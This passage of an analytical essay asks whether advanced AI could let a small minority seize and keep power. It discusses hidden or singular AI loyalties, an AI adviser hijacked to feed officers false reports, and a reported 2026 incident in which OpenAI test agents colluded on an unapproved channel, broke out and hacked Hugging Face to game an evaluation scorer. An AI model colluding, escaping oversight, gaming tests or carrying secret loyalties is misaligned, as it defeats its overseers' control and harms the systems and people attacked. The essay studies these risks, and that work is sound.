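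Surveillance also reduced the need for some kinds of collaborators. Police forces that bought AI hired fewer people the next year, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk work instead of patrols. In La Boétie's terms, a ruler with facial recognition needs to borrow fewer of his subjects' eyes. Smith expected repression to become cheaper in this way.

In November 2022, after the period the study covers, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite the surveillance cameras. Police later traced some protesters through their phones. The government dropped most restrictions within weeks, and the Communist Party stayed in power. Surveillance did not stop people from gathering when anger was widespread, but it made staying anonymous and organising again harder.

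Access to people's communications can also help a government choose its victims in war. The political scientist Anita Gohdes found in *Repression Technology* (2020) that during Syria's civil war, government killings were more likely to target particular people, rather than be indiscriminate, where the internet was working. This supports the idea that surveillance can replace some of the information soldiers once got by talking to villagers.

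### The people behind the machines

The evidence on weapons so far fits Orwell better than Smith, largely because drones still need so many people. According to Mint, at most two in ten members of a military face combat. If an army of 100,000 replaced all its fighters with machines, it would still need at least 80,000 people to supply, repair and direct them. Smith's forecast therefore depends at least as much on automating support work as on drones that can choose their own targets. AI's biggest military uses are already in support work, such as intelligence, planning and logistics.

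The companies that supply military AI can also refuse to cooperate. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed publicly about the limits of its use. Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, though American officials said Claude was proving useful in Iran, and the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The dispute resembled a defection, but it could not stop the war while another supplier was willing to take Anthropic's place. A minority that owned its AI outright would not have to worry about a supplier refusing.

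None of these wars was between a tiny group and a whole population. The United States has far more people than Iran, and Russia has far more than Ukraine. Both sides in each war also had drones. Myanmar's army comes closest to being a small ruling minority, but it has at least tens of thousands of soldiers. Despite its jets, helicopters and growing drone fleet, it was so short of soldiers in 2024 that it began to conscript young people from the population it was fighting.

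## What analyses of an AI-enabled minority assume and conclude

Even with aircraft and drones, Myanmar's generals still needed soldiers. Writers who think AI could free a small group from the historical limits on minority rule assume that machines will eventually need far fewer people, or none. They discuss AI systems more capable than any that exist, so their case depends more on reasoning than on evidence.

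### Loyal machines in place of soldiers and officials

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the most detailed version of this case, a report on AI-enabled coups that Forethought published in April 2025. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. They think such AI would create three new dangers.

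One analysis describes how AI systems might openly obey one leader and nobody else, which it calls singular loyalty. In one of its scenarios, an army threatened by a foreign rival hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which the robots should follow when the law and the leader's orders conflict, so they sometimes obey illegal orders.

AI systems could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of a leading AI company might replace his researchers with obedient AI and tell it to give the next generation of systems a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually the army would buy systems that had it. Auditors might not detect it, especially if their own AI was weaker than the company's.

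The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people have AI capabilities that nobody else can match. They could then seize power even if the army and the government had never adopted AI. Developers already restrict their most dangerous models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

Replacing soldiers and officials with machines would remove the possibility of defection. A soldier may refuse to shoot because his sister is in the crowd, because he thinks the order is wrong, or because he expects the regime to fall. A machine built to obey would have no relatives or career to protect, so Singh's theory that officers back the likely winner would not apply to it.

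Four political scientists led by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival*. The theory helps to show what a ruler would gain. The selectorate is everyone who could become one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support he needs.

Here is a simplified example. A ruler has a billion dollars a year and needs 100 supporters from a selectorate of 10,000. A rival who also needs 100 could pay each of them 10 million dollars. But the rival might choose anyone, so a supporter who changes sides has only a 1 per cent chance of a place in the new coalition. On average he can expect 100,000 dollars. The present ruler can keep all his supporters by paying each of them slightly more than that, about 10 million dollars in total, and keep the other 990 million. If he needed 5,000 supporters, the same reasoning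 would cost him half his revenue. In general, with W people in the coalition and S in the selectorate, he has to give away a share of W/S. (The full theory also allows for the bribes a rival would pay at the moment of taking power.)

If AI did the supporters' work, W would approach zero. The ruler could keep almost everything and would have less reason to look after the population. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals instead of taxes often become less accountable to their citizens.

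But the ruler in the example is safe partly because his supporters fear losing their places. A ruler without supporters loses that protection, and a rival would need only a way to command the machines. The few people with that access would be a much greater danger to the ruler than the billions without it.

The most immediate objection is that robots able to replace an army don't exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) wrote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person", though improving rapidly. Even in Ukraine, where the need is urgent, people still steer most attack drones.

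Machines might also refuse orders if people built them to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect developers to face pressure to make AI systems follow laws and ethical norms, so they do not expect the systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. They recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups. They also want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers and to prevent any one person from commanding enough machines to seize power.

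If those rules worked, a robot might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript would. Judging what is legal could still be hard for a machine in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree. A group that had already taken power could also retrain the machines or change the law, so the rules protect better against a seizure of power than against an established regime.

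### How many AI workers a minority could run

In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AI systems could outnumber people even if each was no more capable than a person. He imagined an AI that can do anything a human can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system usually takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the computers used for training can then run a great many copies.

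Using figures based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training the AI would take 10^30 calculations and that each copy would need 10^14 calculations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. If training took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies for the following year. That is roughly 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and Karnofsky thought their number could soon reach billions.

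The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million. Forethought estimates that a single AI project could run far more by 2030, from 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. But this assumes that AI will be as efficient as the human brain by then, which may not happen.

Karnofsky answers the argument from numbers by suggesting that the majority might stop being the majority. A small group of humans would most obviously use so many AI remote workers for surveillance. With 300 million copies, the group would have one for every 27 people on Earth, whereas the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about one full-time employee for every 180 citizens. But remote workers cannot do physical tasks such as holding a bridge or arresting people.

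Running 300 million copies would also take about 30 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. Each H100 can do about 10^15 calculations per second and draws up to 700 watts, so the chips would need up to 21 gigawatts of electricity before cooling, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips are more efficient, but an operation on this scale would still be impossible to hide and difficult to guard.

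Other people with chips could also run copies of AI systems. Karnofsky rejects the idea that a balance of power between different AI owners would protect humanity, but only because he assumes that the AI systems would join together. If the threat came from a human minority instead, rival companies and governments might keep control of their own AI. If that minority had half of the world's computing power, everyone else would have as many AI workers and nearly all the people.

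### How a small lead could become a large one

Two economies that double every 30 years stay in the same proportion to each other, however long they grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this changes if growth itself keeps accelerating. They use a simple formula for an economy's size at time t:

E(t) = e^(t^n)

If n is 1, growth is exponential, and if n is above 1, it is faster than exponential. Suppose one group is ahead of another on the same curve by an amount of time c. The leader's economy is then larger by this factor:

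e^((t + c)^n − t^n)

With n = 1 and a head start of c = 1, the leader is always 2.7 times as large as the follower. With n = 2 and the same head start, the leader is 2.7 times as large at t = 0, about 20 times at t = 1, about 150 times at t = 2 and more than 1,000 times at t = 3. The follower falls further behind even though it has made no mistake and is growing faster all the time.

Growth might accelerate like this if machines could make more machines. Today, extra factories are of limited use without extra workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a $100,000 robot that could replace a worker earning $50,000 a year and work five times as many hours. It would do about $250,000 worth of work a year and cost perhaps $25,000 to run, so it would pay for itself in less than six months. Its owner could then buy a second robot, and the earnings from both could pay for more. No robot can do this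 yet, and prices for its work would fall as robots multiplied, but the example shows why the number of workers might no longer depend on how many people are born.

They also think AI could produce a century of technological progress within a decade, while people would think and organise no faster than before. They compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Mapuche had two generations to master the horse, but a majority facing an AI-enabled minority might have to adapt to a new weapon every few months. The minority's leaders would be no faster unless they let AI make more of their decisions.

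In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson examines whether accelerating growth would let one country leave the others behind. Because countries can trade, the answer depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it acted alone, the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the others. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share to about 70 per cent, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution.

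Even then, no country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and suppliers in several other countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere by two thirds. He thinks a leading country might accept this, because an economy that doubled every year, or eventually every week, would soon recover. But this would work only if the country could rebuild the chip industry while growing. It would need many skilled people to do so until robots could take over, which would give engineers the kind of power that South African miners once had.

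Davidson is more convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart, and anyone who can use an AI model can train another on its answers. Whichever country leads in AI, most of the world's factories are also outside it, so the leading country's companies would earn the most by selling AI to foreign manufacturers, who would then build the new machines abroad.

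Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Democracies would probably find this hard, because their companies want to sell and many of their citizens would object. He suggests that a small group might do it after a coup, if obedient AI ran the government and the economy for it. The argument from accelerating growth is therefore stronger for a minority that already controls the leading state than for one still trying to take control of it.

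A group could outgrow everyone else economically without ruling them. If it produced 99 per cent of the world's goods, it might leave other people alone, and they would be disenfranchised rather than governed. But it could also build weapons on a scale they could not match.

### How quickly AI spreads

Recent figures suggest that AI developers do not keep a large lead for long. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave its highest score, 58 points on its combined index, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Xiaomi reported 46.3 points for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in late 2025 that open models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones.

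These comparisons cover only released models, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. A general index is also a poor measure of specialised abilities such as weapons design, which developers would be unlikely to share.

A short delay would matter more if progress sped up. At ten times the usual pace, being three months behind would mean missing two and a half years of ordinary progress. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also expect fewer competitors, because training is becoming more expensive and the first company to automate AI research could extend its lead. Governments might merge projects for security reasons. If AI did all the research, there would be no human researchers to leak its results or join a rival company.

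The majority would also need computers to run the models. Someone in an occupied city might have a small model on a laptop, which could translate, teach and help spot false messages. It would not match the models that a minority could run if it had taken over the large data centres. Buterin's hope that everyone will have loyal AI therefore requires people to keep control of a good deal of hardware as well as software.

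On present evidence, exclusive access to advanced AI looks hard to keep for years but possible for months. A coup takes much less than a year, so the spread of AI to others may do more to weaken a minority's rule than to prevent it from seizing power. If the minority uses those months to take the chip factories and data centres, it could stop that spread.

### Whether AI could divide the majority

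An AI-enabled minority might try to use persuasion to create the kind of divided population that Cortés found. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are the stronger evidence, because it is easier to tell a researcher you have changed your mind than to give away money.

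An AI can also hold far more conversations than a human canvasser. The 300 million AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario could talk to every person on Earth for almost an hour a day.

Still, the study is a preprint, and giving money to a cause is very different from informing on a neighbour or breaking a strike. People also have little reason to see a canvasser as an enemy. They might respond very differently to an AI they knew belonged to their rulers, or refuse to talk to it. The majority could also try to persuade the engineers who maintained the minority's machines, if it had comparable AI and could reach them.

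A minority might be able to take power without persuading anyone that it deserved to rule. Forethought describes a coup in which plotters take control of an AI system that officers rely on for advice, then use it to tell them all at the same time that the army supports the coup. If Singh is right about how officers choose sides, the false report could decide the outcome. Several independent advisers, or a working radio station that the plotters did not control, would make this harder.

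### When the minority's own tools fail

La Boétie's tyrant depended on his subjects to watch people and use force for him. A minority that replaced those subjects with AI would depend on the AI instead, and an incident in July 2026 shows that even a leading developer can lose control of its systems.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, mainly an internal research model, with some of their safeguards reduced. By OpenAI's account, the AI agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' computer systems. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

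*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that AI agents coordinated over several days on an unapproved message board. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation on OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used the board between 7 and 13 July. METR found that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

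The agents were trying to get a high score on a test, not to overthrow OpenAI. The company said they were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026), and the investigators found that they were trying to get the test's automatic scorer to accept cheating. OpenAI had not authorised their methods and did not notice them in time. It had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

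The incident shows that many AI agents can work together against their owner's wishes without being disloyal in any human sense. It does not show how likely this would be among police robots, because a ruling group would presumably not reduce their safeguards or set them hacking exercises. A company can stop a test when its agents do this, but a regime whose entire police force ran on one system would lose that force by switching the system off.

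The minority's machines might also share a flaw. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that if one developer's AI designed most military systems in a hurry, a few vulnerabilities could expose most of those systems to a hacker. They present this as a way to carry out a coup, but it would also endanger a group that had already carried one out. The experiments with Go programs make this danger more believable.

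Even a fatal weakness of this kind might not help the majority. If the machines stopped, people could try to take back the government, although they would suffer too if their food and electricity depended on the same AI. If an engineer had given the machines a secret loyalty to himself, he would become the new ruler. A foreign government that broke into them could also take power. If the AI systems had hidden aims of their own, they might end up in charge. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup that relied on such systems could succeed for a while, until the systems took power from the people who had used them.

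The argument that the many eventually win depends on counting the minority's fall as the majority's victory. Egypt and Haiti showed that this was often a mistake even when armies were human. It could be a mistake more often with an army of machines, because the weapons would keep working for whoever controlled them next, and that person would need no more popular support than their predecessor.

### Whether AI could make minority rule permanent

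Regimes have always had to replace the people who run them. Children do not share all their parents' beliefs, and officials who were loyal to a founder may not be loyal to his son. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove this source of change. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries, partly because people can copy them exactly. An AI system's values might likewise be stored and copied, so a regime could have AI officials that never die and whose values stay the same.

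This could make a regime last much longer. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent risk of collapse at each succession would probably end a group's rule within about 210 years. If loyal AI officials cut the risk to 1 per cent, the group would have an even chance of lasting about 2,000 years. It would still fall eventually unless the risk kept shrinking fast enough.

AI officials would also face events that nobody foresaw when they were trained. They might respond badly to a new disease or a new kind of weapon if their values and methods were completely fixed, but if they could adapt, they might gradually move away from what the founders wanted. It may be possible to keep a system's aims fixed while its methods improve, but nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

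Disagreements within the group may be harder to prevent. If ten people seize power together with machines that obey all ten, the machines must follow somebody when the ten disagree, and each member has a reason to make sure they follow him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that a successful coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI. His allies can foresee this, so they have a reason to remove him first.

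Davidson describes a similar problem in Forethought's essay on economic growth. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy worked together to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Knowing this, the 51 might decide never to start. He thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could prevent later splits, and that AI might help people make promises they cannot break. Such promises would be especially valuable to a small group that had just broken its country's laws to take power, but they would also be harder to trust.

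Even writers who take permanent rule seriously are unsure about it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky lists the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years among the weakest parts of his argument, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by MacAskill, discusses how events this century could have extremely long-lasting effects. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AI-enforced institutions, worldwide concentration of power and the first immortal beings among the ways this could happen. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough to justify work on it now.

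*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a case for permanent disempowerment must explain why every realistic way of regaining influence has disappeared. Showing that people have handed important decisions to AI is not enough, because they may still be able to replace the system or change the rules. For an AI-enabled minority, the case would have to explain how the group could keep billions of people from ever again controlling enough computers, factories and weapons to challenge it, and how its members could avoid infighting that would give the majority an opening.
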